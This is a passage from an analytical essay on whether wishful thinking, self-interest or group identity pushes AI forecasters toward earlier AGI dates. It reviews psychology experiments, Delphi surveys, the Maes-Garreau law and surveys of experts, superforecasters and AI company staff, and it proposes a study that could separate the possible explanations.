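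In these cases, people may expect an outcome because they want it. But voters may also come to support a candidate because they think he will win, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. Or the wish and the expectation may share another cause. For example, knowing a lot about a candidate's strengths may lead a voter both to like him and to expect him to win.

A shared cause can produce a sizeable correlation between liking AI and expecting AGI soon without any wishful thinking. Suppose 50 out of 100 people have watched an impressive AI demonstration. Of those who saw it, 80% like AI and 80% expect AGI soon, while both figures are 20% among the rest. Within each group, liking AI makes no difference to whether a person expects AGI soon.

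| | Like AI | Of these, expect AGI soon | Don't like AI | Of these, expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the demonstration | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| Didn't see it | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Everyone | 50 | 34 (68%) | 50 | 16 (32%) |

In the group as a whole, people who like AI are more than twice as likely to expect AGI soon, and the correlation is 0.36. A researcher who didn't know about the demonstration could easily mistake this for wishful thinking. Questioning the same people several times would help show whether the liking or the expectation changed first, but Krizan and Windschitl found few studies that did this. They thought only experiments could show that a wish had changed an expectation.

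Sometimes a wish should raise a forecast. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder, so she is right to think her chances are better. Krizan and Windschitl therefore left out studies in which people had real control over the outcome. The head of an AI company who wants AGI soon can spend more on building it, and so has some reason to expect it earlier, but Nora's wish for AGI to arrive by 2029 does nothing to bring it about.

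### Experiments that give people a wish

In the usual experiment, researchers give some people a reason to want an outcome, often by promising them money if it happens. They choose these people at random, so those who want the outcome are no better informed about it than those who don't.

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) tested whether wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely, and mostly found no effect. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People who would gain money if that colour was drawn gave no higher probability than people who would lose money. In two more experiments, people read stories about contests, such as parents fighting for custody of a child or firms bidding for a contract. Details that made one contestant more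 appealing didn't make readers think that contestant was more likely to win. A slight effect appeared only when readers would win money if that contestant won.

The last experiment was closest to real forecasting. People estimated the probability that the Dow Jones average, an index of American share prices, would move by more than 20 points in a week. Some would win a prize if it did and others if it didn't, and both groups had a financial incentive to be accurate. Those who wanted a large move didn't think it was any more likely than the others did. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008) returned to the question in *Predicting World Cup Results*, choosing football because wishful thinking is notoriously common there. They described the effect as "Still Elusive" in the title of a companion chapter on the same tournament.

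Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that a wish can affect which evidence comes to mind, but not the probability people assign once they see the evidence. If so, their experiments with grids and beads left little room for bias, because everyone could see all the relevant evidence. Nora decides which papers to read and which trend to extend, so her forecast could be biased even if the probability she gives is fair based on the evidence she has collected.

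Other researchers have found large effects, but almost always in one kind of experiment. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010), in *The desirability bias in predictions*, summarise the pattern that two of them had found in the 2007 review:

| What people forecast | What they have to say | Effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pure chance, such as a card draw | Which outcome will happen | Large |
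| Pure chance, such as a card draw | How likely an outcome is | Almost none |
| Something other than pure chance, such as a contest | Which outcome will happen | No studies located |
| Something other than pure chance, such as a contest | How likely an outcome is | Small but statistically significant |

Most of the large effects come from experiments in which people predict whether the next card drawn from a deck will be marked. All 12 such experiments in the review found that people predicted a marked card more often when it would win them money. A timeline like Nora's belongs in the last row of the table because it gives the probability of AGI by each date, and AGI's arrival isn't a random event like a card draw.

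### Guesses and probabilities

Windschitl and colleagues ran five experiments to find out why card predictions were so different. In the first, 15 students saw 30 decks of ten cards. Each card had one of two marks, and the students knew how many cards had each. They predicted which mark would be drawn from each deck and earned 25 cents for each correct prediction. Drawing a particular mark could also win them a dollar, lose them a dollar or make no difference, whatever they had predicted. The sensible strategy was therefore to predict the more common mark and ignore the dollar. A computer displayed the dollar values out of the experimenter's sight to prevent hints.

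The students predicted a mark 69% of the time when it would win them a dollar, 50% when it was worth nothing and 38% when it would cost them a dollar. The effect was largest when the deck held five cards of each kind, with students predicting the winning mark 90% of the time and the losing mark 23%.

The next experiment replaced some students' cards with trivia questions, such as whether a blue whale or a lion makes the louder noise. Again, one answer could win or lose them a dollar if it was true. The 39 students who answered these questions chose an answer 58% of the time when they would win a dollar if it was true, and 52% of the time when they would lose one, a difference small enough to be chance. But the bias returned in a third experiment, with questions the students had no basis for answering, such as whether Paris first had a police force in 1667 or 1676. In that experiment, the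 figures were 48% and 31%.

The fourth experiment compared two ways of asking about the same cards. Students who had to name a mark named a given one 72% of the time when it would win them a dollar and 38% when it would lose them one. Other students rated each mark's likelihood on a sliding scale, and their answers averaged 53% and 48% in the same two cases. The gap between these averages narrowly missed statistical significance, but only about two dozen students used the scale, too few to rule out a small bias.

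In the last experiment, 44 students gave two answers for each deck, a "statistical assessment" and a "hunch or intuition". Their statistical assessments showed no bias. Their hunches averaged about 57% for marks that would win them a dollar and 49% for marks that would lose them one.

Windschitl and colleagues explain this as biased guessing, in which people judge the evidence fairly but tend to fill in any part of the answer that feels arbitrary with what they want. A student who wants a blue card and knows that four in ten are blue can say "40%" and still predict blue, since blue might well come up. But if what she knows suggests that a whale is louder than a lion, answering "lion" would feel like contradicting herself. The students' general optimism, measured by a standard questionnaire, didn't predict how biased they were.

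Timelines are probabilities, which these students gave with little bias. But forecasters also rely on intuition, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged, and the students' wishes had the most effect on their hunches. If the same is true of AI forecasters, we should expect more bias in the parts of a timeline that rest on intuition, such as how much remains to be done once AI can automate coding, than in the parts that come from data. Forecasters who have to give a single year may also show more bias than those who assign a probability to every year.

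### Stronger wishes and longer experience

The wish not to have wasted one's career is a stronger motive than a dollar. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022) also tested a stronger motive. In four experiments, 1,116 participants had to identify visual patterns, some of which meant that they might receive an electric shock or lose money. They were less likely to correctly identify the patterns that signaled a possible shock or loss, and more so when the patterns were more ambiguous.

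This result is hard to dismiss as guessing about a card, because the correct answer was in front of the participants. It also supports Herd's claim that bias has more influence where the evidence is unclear. But the bias made participants more likely to miss a threat. If Nora's fear of AGI works in the same way, it should make her slower to notice signs that AGI is close, and her date should be too late. The experiments therefore give more support to the claim that wishes can affect judgments than to the claim that they lead invested forecasters to give early dates.

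Experience may not remove the bias either. Massey (2011) reported that people who made predictions repeatedly were as optimistic after four months as they had been after four weeks, and that their optimism came from desire. The optimism can persist because experience gives people information that helps them tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but that they can also use to justify the outcome they want. Someone who has followed AI for ten years may therefore be much better than a newcomer at predicting which benchmarks AI will beat first, and still expect it to beat all of them sooner than it will.

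### Apparent optimism without a wish

Many psychologists consider it well established that people are too optimistic about their own lives. Most of the evidence comes from asking people to compare themselves with others, for example by rating their risk of heart disease from −3 (much lower than average) to +3 (much higher). Because everyone's risks average out to the average risk, one might expect an unbiased group's ratings to average zero, but ratings for unpleasant events usually average less than zero.

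Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, show that people with no bias at all can produce this result. Imagine that everyone knows for certain whether they will get lung cancer, which about 6% of people in Britain do. Those 6% answer +3. The other 94% know that their risk is below average and modestly answer −1. The group's average is then:

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

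The group looks optimistic even though everyone told the truth. To balance the others, the people who will get cancer would have to answer about +15.7, but the scale stops at +3. Small samples make the problem worse because they are more likely to include too few members of a rare group than too many. If only 5 people in a sample of 100 will get cancer, the average falls to −0.8.

The same arithmetic makes people look pessimistic about rare pleasant events, since most people know they won't experience them. Real optimism should raise expectations of both common and rare pleasant events, so researchers can distinguish it from the statistical effect. Harris and colleagues ran five studies that controlled for these statistical effects and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people gave severe outcomes higher probabilities than neutral ones, the opposite of what wishful thinking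 would produce.

That last finding matters for forecasters who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone might overestimate the probability of a terrible outcome simply because it is terrible, without getting any satisfaction or purpose from expecting it. But in the experiments on electric shocks, people were slow to recognise a threat in an ambiguous pattern, whereas people asked directly about serious misfortunes gave them too high a probability. So we can't assume that someone who dreads AGI will forecast it too early or too late.

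### Political identity and a table of numbers

The best-known test of identity-protective cognition, in which people defend their group or self-image, comes from Dan Kahan and colleagues. They asked people to interpret the results of a made-up study of gun control. The task was hard enough that a quick look could mislead. Here is a table of the same kind, with invented numbers:

| | Gun deaths fell | Gun deaths rose |
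|---|---|---|
| Cities that introduced gun control | 210 | 70 |
| Cities that didn't | 90 | 10 |

In the table, deaths fell in 210 of the 280 cities with gun control (75%) and in 90 of the 100 cities without it (90%), so cities without gun control did better. A hurried reader may conclude that gun control worked, because 210 is the largest number in the table and is three times the number of cities with gun control where deaths rose. Swapping the labels of the two rows reverses the correct answer.

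A supporter of gun control who glances at this table sees what she hoped to see and may stop there. An opponent has a reason to look again and work out the percentages. If the labels were swapped, the supporter would be the one with a reason to check.

Kahan and colleagues also tested people's numeracy, or skill with numbers. Numerate people did better when the table was about a skin cream or when the correct answer suited their politics. When the correct answer went against their politics, they did no better than anyone else. Political disagreement about the table was therefore greatest among the most numerate people. Kahan's theory of "motivated numeracy" is that people use their skill with numbers to defend their side. If people also do this when forecasting AI, a field full of mathematicians and programmers would have little protection against bias and might be especially prone to it.

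Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, about twice as many as in the original. By then, one independent team had replicated the finding, six had failed to, and three had mixed results. Kahan and a colleague had suggested that the failures came from small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues first confirmed with one of the original researchers that their panel was representative enough. Each participant received a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

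People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not, so numeracy didn't increase this gap. On gun control, the subject of the original test, the gap was about 19 points among the less numerate half and 2 points among the more numerate half. Kahan's theory predicts the opposite, although the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

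So we have no good reason to think that Nora's skill with numbers makes her more biased. But in the full sample, such skill didn't make people less biased either. People who were better with numbers made fewer mistakes overall, and the mistakes they did make still favoured their own side.

### Prior beliefs can look like motives

A 9-point gap doesn't prove that people were protecting an identity, because supporters of gun control also tend to believe that it works. Someone with no political feelings could make the same mistakes by relying on what she already believes.

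Suppose Ann has read many studies of gun control and is 90% sure that any new one will find that it reduces deaths. She also knows that she misreads tables like this one 30% of the time. She works through the numbers and gets the opposite result. Either the study is unusual or she has made a mistake, and Bayes' rule gives the odds that the table really shows a reduction:

(0.9 × 0.3) : (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 : 0.07, or about 3.9 to 1

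Ann should therefore be about 79% confident that she misread the table. If she can't check it again, her best answer is that gun control reduced deaths. In this case she is wrong, but not because she wanted gun control to work.

Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for people's earlier beliefs. People were about 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched those beliefs. Accounting for them shrank the gap linked to political identity only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. This suggests that identity has an effect of its own, but an eleven-minute survey can measure beliefs only roughly, so some of the 8.1 points may still come from beliefs it missed.

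Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, looked for the same bias in a less partisan dispute. They asked 556 people in Britain, and then another 1,198, to interpret two fictitious studies of stricter rules on carbon emissions. Emissions fell under the rules in one study and rose in the other. Because each person saw both, the researchers could distinguish people who leaned towards one conclusion from people who found tables difficult. People tended to read the studies in line with their attitude to the rules, and numeracy didn't change how strongly they did so. But more numerate people were better at noticing that the studies had opposite results.

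Hutmacher and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they measured attitude by whether people thought governments should impose stricter rules. People who thought so presumably also believed that such rules reduce emissions. The bias could have come from that belief, as it did for Ann.

The same problem affects one of the signs of bias in Nora's reasoning. If she picks apart a study that points to 2060 but accepts an equally weak one that points to 2030, she may be protecting her career choice. Or she may be checking the more surprising result more carefully, as most scientists would. A better test would compare her with someone who also expects AGI in 2029 but has no personal stake in that date. If both are equally critical of the 2060 study, their shared belief is enough to explain Nora's criticism.

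### Experts forecasting their own technologies

Industry experts resemble AI forecasters more than students or voters do, because they predict developments years away in their own fields. Much of the evidence about them comes from Delphi surveys, in which a panel answers the same questions several times. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers, so people can reconsider without having to defer to a senior colleague.

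*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compared the answers of different kinds of experts in a German technology Delphi from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. Experts who rated their own knowledge more highly were more optimistic. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. The effect was stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for changes in how organisations work.

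The pattern fits the view that having a stake makes people optimistic, but Tichy gave two reasons for it. One was the experts' involvement in their field, which could include a wish for it to succeed. The other was that they underestimated how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it. An engineer who has solved the technical problem may not know how long buyers and regulators will take. Underestimating these difficulties would make AI researchers worse at predicting when AI will transform the economy than at predicting when it will first have some ability in a laboratory, even if they had no wish for either.

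Selection could also contribute, since people who are optimistic about a technology are more likely to start a business in it. A gap between top experts and everyone else doesn't by itself show who is closer to the truth.

In *Desirability bias in foresight*, Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011) found that experts in six Delphi studies gave desirable developments higher probabilities than neutral ones, and undesirable developments lower probabilities. These differences narrowed over successive rounds but didn't always disappear. Ecken and colleagues warned that a Delphi could mislead decision-makers if its experts all wanted the same thing, because there would be no opposing wishes to balance the panel's errors.

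Additional survey rounds may have the least effect on the people whose forecasts most need correcting. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* ("The influence of expertise on response behaviour in Delphi studies", 2001) analysed Germany's Delphi '98, in which experts judged when more than 1,000 developments would happen. The more expert participants were, the less willing they were to move towards the average answer. In most of the survey's 12 fields, less expert participants were also more likely to drop out before the second round. If the top experts in such a survey are also the most optimistic, as Tichy found, the panel's average could become more optimistic between rounds just because other people had left. But an expert who refuses to move may have good reasons that the rest of the panel lacks.

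None of these surveys assigned wishes at random, so a link between what experts want and what they expect could have the same explanations as the link among voters. A survey of remote work by Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022), *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future*, shows how much this matters. The researchers turned ideas from 460 people into 35 scenarios. In March 2021 they asked 108 people who worked at least partly from home how desirable each scenario was, how common it already was, and how common it would be in 2030.

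Desirability had a correlation of 0.43 with how common people expected a scenario to be in 2030. It also had a correlation of 0.33 with how common they thought the scenario already was in 2021, so the 2030 correlation may not be explained by wishful forecasting alone. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one rating that goes along with variation in the other, which is 18% for 2030 and 11% for 2021. By this measure, more than half of the link between desirability and the 2030 forecasts was already present in people's ratings of 2021.

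People may have come to like the arrangements they were used to, or employers may already have adopted the ones staff preferred. People's wishes could also have influenced how they saw the present. The link may be stronger for 2030 because people were hopeful, or because they reasonably expected employers to keep giving staff what they wanted. Kauffeld and colleagues interpreted the increase as a sign of optimism, but this doesn't show whether the optimism was justified.

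The participants didn't rule out everything they disliked. They strongly disliked constant pressure to be available, but on average gave it a 57% rating for 2030. They also disliked algorithms evaluating employees' performance without human involvement, and still expected this to rise from 12% to 40%. Wishes may have affected these forecasts, but they didn't stop people from expecting a large change they would hate. Many AI safety researchers report the same expectation about AGI.

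### How far this applies to AI forecasters

The students' wishes were small and brief, and they had only a small effect on probabilities. Students who rated cards on a scale rated a mark 2.6 points more likely when it would win them a dollar than when it was worth nothing. If Nora's need for purpose had the same effect, she would have said 47% without it instead of 50%. If her chance that AGI has arrived rises by five points a year around 2029, her wish would have made her median only about six months too early, far too little to explain the gap between 2029 and 2050.

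But Nora's wish could affect her over years rather than minutes, and her forecast depends on many judgements. Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence is that AI needs ten more doublings of task length, each taking twelve months, so AGI is ten years away. If her wish reduces both figures by a tenth, she will expect nine doublings of 10.8 months each, and AGI will seem about eight years away. Neither change would look unreasonable to her or to a reader. If Bar-Hillel and Budescu are right that wishes influence which evidence comes to mind, she may also have started from a one-sided set of studies. An experiment that shows everyone the same deck of cards can't measure that effect.

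The students wanted a dollar, so the experimenters knew which way any bias would go. Nora has several wishes, and they could bias her forecast toward different dates. An experiment that isolates one wish can show that it has an effect, but not which of Nora's wishes would affect her forecast most.

Like Nora, the voters belong to groups that share a view. But American political parties are large, and a voter has little reason to care whether she reads a table correctly. Nora's friends may admire careful forecasting, in which case she could protect her standing with them by trying to be accurate. That incentive would help most on questions they can score soon. Nobody can yet tell which members of the group are accurate about AGI itself, so agreeing with respected colleagues may be the easiest way to look careful.

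Industry panels have the most in common with AI forecasters, including long horizons, specialist knowledge and careers that depend on the subject. But they provide the weakest evidence about causes, because nobody decided at random which experts would have a stake. An AI safety fellowship with more good applicants than places could provide stronger evidence by choosing by lottery among applicants it considers equally strong, and asking all of them for their timelines before the draw and a year later. If the winners' and losers' timelines diverged, selection couldn't explain the gap, but the winners' new colleagues and extra reading about AI might. To separate those influences from the need for the work to matter, the organisers could give some of the losers the same reading and discussions without the job.

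## Do AI dates vary with the forecaster's stake?

Age is a good way to test whether the hope of escaping death makes older forecasters predict a shorter wait for transformative AI. Unlike a forecaster's job or friends, her age can't be a result of what she expects from AI.

### The Maes-Garreau law

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the term "Maes-Garreau Point" in a 2007 post of that name on his blog, The Technium. The point is the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. Kelly's law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date.

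Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. They expected the first superhuman AI to work out how to do this, so they only had to survive until it existed. For a talk in 1993, Maes collected as many public predictions of mind uploading as she could find and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two years matched for every predictor. The journalist Joel Garreau later noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies too.

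Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the result. She could also include only people who had made their predictions public, and someone who expects uploading a century after their own death has little reason to announce it. Kelly then collected predictions of the singularity. About half of the predictors expected it before they died, but only if he assumed that they would live to 100. That is less than the "most" the law claims, even with an assumption that favours it.

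Kelly also suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they may place their predictions within the period they can picture. Because this explanation doesn't involve fear of death, even a strong match between predicted dates and lifespans wouldn't show that wishful thinking had caused it.

### Three tests of the law

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single date, for example by taking the middle of a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected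 death.

This tests a narrower claim than Kelly's, since his law covers any date before death. Sotala tested the broader claim more roughly, assuming that people live to 80. Using only each person's earliest prediction, he found that 19 people expected AI within their lifetime and 27 expected it later. But the count was biased against the law, because Sotala included people of unknown age if they would obviously be dead by the date they predicted, and left out people of unknown age who gave earlier dates.

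The third test doesn't require an estimate of when each forecaster will die. If everyone predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years, a 50-year-old 30 and a 70-year-old 10, so age and predicted wait would have a correlation of −1. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 in a later version of the same database. Older people expected AI slightly sooner, but age accounted for only about 0.03% of the variation in predicted waits.

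These results make it unlikely that an age-linked hope of survival had much influence on public predictions of human-level AI. They don't quite rule it out, because the hope of being saved could have made older researchers' dates earlier while memories of AI's failed booms made them later, so that the two effects cancelled out. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI wouldn't directly save anyone from death, whereas uploading might. So the law could hold for the predictions Maes collected but not for AI timelines.

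The null result also doesn't rule out most of the other motives. A 35-year-old and a 60-year-old may both want their work to matter within the next ten years, or want to agree with their friends, and neither wish would produce a correlation with age. The test has also become less useful as timelines have shortened, because a median of 2029 falls within the expected lifetime of nearly every working forecaster, whatever their reasons for giving it.

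### An apparent lack of difference between experts and others

Armstrong and Sotala did find that 34 of the 95 timelines put AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. One proposed explanation, much like O'Sullivan's, is that forecasters who choose such a date get credit now but can't be proved wrong during their current careers. This motive needn't vary with age. A habit of saying "about twenty years" would also produce the same pattern.

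The 2012 paper also concluded, because of a misread spreadsheet, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. That would have suggested that a professional stake in AI makes no difference to people's dates. Grace (2016) explains the mistake in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The public version of the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert, but it had one showing how each person had arrived at a prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently treated "expert authority" as meaning "expert". Exactly 62 predictions had that label, the same as the number of experts in their paper, and both men accepted that there had been a mistake.

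The difference matters because the column could count an AI researcher who argued for a date as a non-expert and an outsider who relied on experts as an expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. The mistake doesn't affect the tests of the Maes-Garreau law, which didn't use that column.

After the correction, Armstrong divided an edited version of the data by what the predictors did:

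| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. But people whose work depended most directly on AGI tended to give nearer dates. Knowledge alone doesn't explain this well, because futurists presumably knew less about AI than AI researchers did, yet chose the 10–25 year range more often. Selection could explain both gaps, since someone who expects dramatic change has more reason to become a futurist.

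### Experts who answered a poll in 1973

The database contains predictions that people chose to make. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, instead polled people working in or around the field about when AI would reach the level of an adult human. Sotala's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the answers:

| Time until adult-level AI | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
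| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

Of the 63 respondents, 46 (73%) chose 50 years or longer. Sotala sorted the database's predictions into the same intervals and found them clearly earlier. He suggested that mainstream experts expect a longer wait than the people whose predictions we usually hear, but warned that this was a single data point.

Michie's respondents also had careers in or near AI, and most of them thought its main goal was at least half a century away, so working in the field evidently doesn't force anyone to give an early date. The published predictors may differ because of the publication bias that AI Impacts described, in which people who expect AI soon are more likely to say so. The comparison is also weak because the database covers six decades and the poll covers one year.

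### Anthropic's staff and the American public

A much larger survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), put mostly the same questions to US adults and to staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the results. Among staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

Details of the survey appear in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum. In August 2026, 10,980 adults from an online panel and 1,334 employees from every department took part. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis excluded them. Staff could skip questions but couldn't answer "don't know". This difference can't account for the gap. Even if 21% of adults had answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, and all of them would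 otherwise have said yes, the public's figure would be only about 52%. Another sample in September put the public's figure at 44%.

The public and staff largely agreed about what AI could do now but disagreed about what it would do next, which counts against the explanation that the public doesn't realise how good AI already is. A difference in information could still explain the disagreement, because staff use the newest models every day and may see how quickly unreleased ones are improving. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of how it affects jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

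Selection alone could produce a gap of this size, because someone who thinks AI will soon make great discoveries has a good reason to apply to Anthropic. The company's workforce also tripled within a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. If so, at least two-thirds of its staff had been there for less than a year, which leaves little time for the job to have changed their expectations. But many of them may have spent years among like-minded people before they applied.

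Staff also have money at stake. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) separates "true believers" and effective altruists at the company from "IPO hopefuls", who hope to profit from its stock market listing. A need for purpose would probably influence the first group's dates most, while expected profit would matter more to the second, but the 91% figure covers all staff together. If the two groups gave the same dates, neither stake would seem very important.

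Sacher and colleagues found that more than half of Anthropic staff thought AI could take over at least four-fifths of their present job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers thought this about their own. This fits poorly with the idea that staff believe whatever suits them, because people who wanted their own skills to stay valuable would have a reason to resist that conclusion. However, AI may be better able to take over jobs at Anthropic, since so much of the work there is programming.

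### Experts and superforecasters

If having a stake in AI leads people to forecast earlier dates, AI experts should give earlier dates than superforecasters, who mostly built their reputations on other subjects. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts people as superforecasters if they finished a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run for US intelligence, or were highly accurate on a public forecasting site. The panel's experts include AI scientists and industry leaders, but also economists and policy researchers.

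The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The milestone was commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

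Both groups put the chance of it happening before 2100 at 80%. These dates assume that it does, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. Someone who gave the median expert's answers would think there was a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance by 2050. Her overall chance would reach 50% when her conditional probability reached 62.5%. The median expert's conditional probability was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that would be around 2057.

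The superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts', the opposite of what we would expect if a stake in AI were the main influence. That difference is small, though, given that the middle 50% of the experts' dates ran from 2039 to 2065. The superforecasters were also earlier on a nearer milestone, when AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Their median was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the general public. But expertise is a poor proxy for having a stake in AI. An economist on the panel may have built a career on doubting that technology changes growth very much, and averaging her answer with that of someone like Nora could hide a bias in each.

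AI Impacts proposed another test, which is to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Across the three groups, they do:

| Group | Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | Median date for the eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 69.8% | 2028 |
| Experts | 57.5% | 2030 |
| Public | 42.0% | 2037 |

Wishful thinking would produce this order, but so would anything else that differed between the groups in the same way, and three averages are weak evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people both questions, so it could look for the link among individuals within each group. That test would still miss someone like Nora, who dreads AGI but needs her work on it to matter.

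### Rival explanations for each gap

The same four explanations are available for all three comparisons, though some fit better than others:

| Comparison | Information | Selection | Incentive | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published predictions are earlier than the 1973 poll | The predictions come from different decades | People who expect AI soon are more likely to publish | Near dates attract attention and money | People who find purpose in AI may be keener to speak |
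| Anthropic staff expect more than US adults | Staff see more of the newest AI | People who expect rapid progress apply | Staff may profit if AI succeeds | Staff want their work to matter |
| Experts are slightly later than superforecasters | Each group has knowledge that the other lacks | The panel chose each group by a different standard | Superforecasters' standing depends on accuracy | Would make experts earlier, so it doesn't explain this gap |

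All of these comparisons use a person's job or group as a proxy for their stake. None separates people by how much of their purpose or identity depends on AI, so the gaps can't show whether personal meaning affects the dates people forecast. The Anthropic survey is consistent with either a large effect or no effect.

### A study that could separate them

Researchers would need to start with people who have no stake yet. They could recruit several thousand computer science students and young engineers, most of whom will never work on AI, and survey them every six months for about five years. In each survey they would ask about the person's stake before asking for dates, because someone who has just said "2029" may exaggerate how much AI matters to her in order to sound consistent.

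Researchers would have to measure each kind of stake separately. Income and shares are easy to record. They could measure purpose by asking how worthwhile a person's plans would seem if AGI turned out to be fifty years away, and identity by asking how many of the person's close friends work on AI and whether the person has published an AGI date. Each participant would then give probabilities for the same AGI milestone and for AI results due within a year or two. Researchers could score the short-term forecasts for accuracy, and a few questions about other technologies would show whether any tendency to predict early or late was specific to AI.

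The study must also follow people who leave the field. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) points out that a group's forecast can change just because people join or leave. If three colleagues say 2030 and a fourth says 2050, their average is 2035. If the fourth leaves, the average falls to 2030, although nobody has changed their mind.

The explanations would then predict different results:

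| Explanation | When people enter the field | When people leave it | On questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Dates move as far as those of outsiders who learn the same things | Dates stay where they were | Entrants become more accurate |
| Selection | Dates were already early | Leavers had already moved to later dates | Any lean towards early dates was there beforehand |
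| Incentive | Dates move most for people with the most money or standing at stake | Dates move back once the rewards stop | The lean grows with the rewards |
| Meaning | Dates move most for people whose purpose depends on AI, even at equal pay | Dates move back only when people find purpose elsewhere | The lean grows with the need for purpose |

More than one row could be true of the same person, but the order of events would help separate them. If Nora's sense of purpose grew first and her date moved six months later, while the dates of others who had read the same material didn't move similarly, meaning would be a better explanation than if her date had moved first. To rule out unnoticed differences between people who enter and people who don't, the researchers could also assign places by lottery, as a fellowship might.

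The study could reveal a large effect of meaning but couldn't exclude a small one, because too few participants would enter the field. Suppose 2% of 5,000 participants do, and that people's medians typically change by about ten years in either direction over the study. With those 100 entrants, the researchers could reliably detect an average shift of about three years. They would need more than 3,000 entrants to detect a shift of six months, which is roughly what the small bias in the card experiments would imply for Nora.

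A company that is hiring quickly could run a smaller version much sooner. It could ask applicants for their forecast dates before deciding whom to hire, ask again after a year, and keep asking those it rejected and those who left. Applicants would have a reason to give the date they thought the company wanted, so someone outside the company would have to collect the answers and keep them from the people doing the hiring.

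## Who has been right about AI so far?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI by 2029 or 2070, but people have predicted smaller steps in AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. For about fifty years, the best-known failed forecasts were too early and came from people who had built their careers or hopes on AI. Since 2021, most scored forecasts have been too late, and people with a large stake in AI have often been more accurate than people with little stake in it.

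### Early dates that failed

In January 1956, according to one of his students, Herbert Simon told a class that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. It was a program that proved theorems in logic. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), predicting that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do.

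Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he said the magazine had misquoted him.

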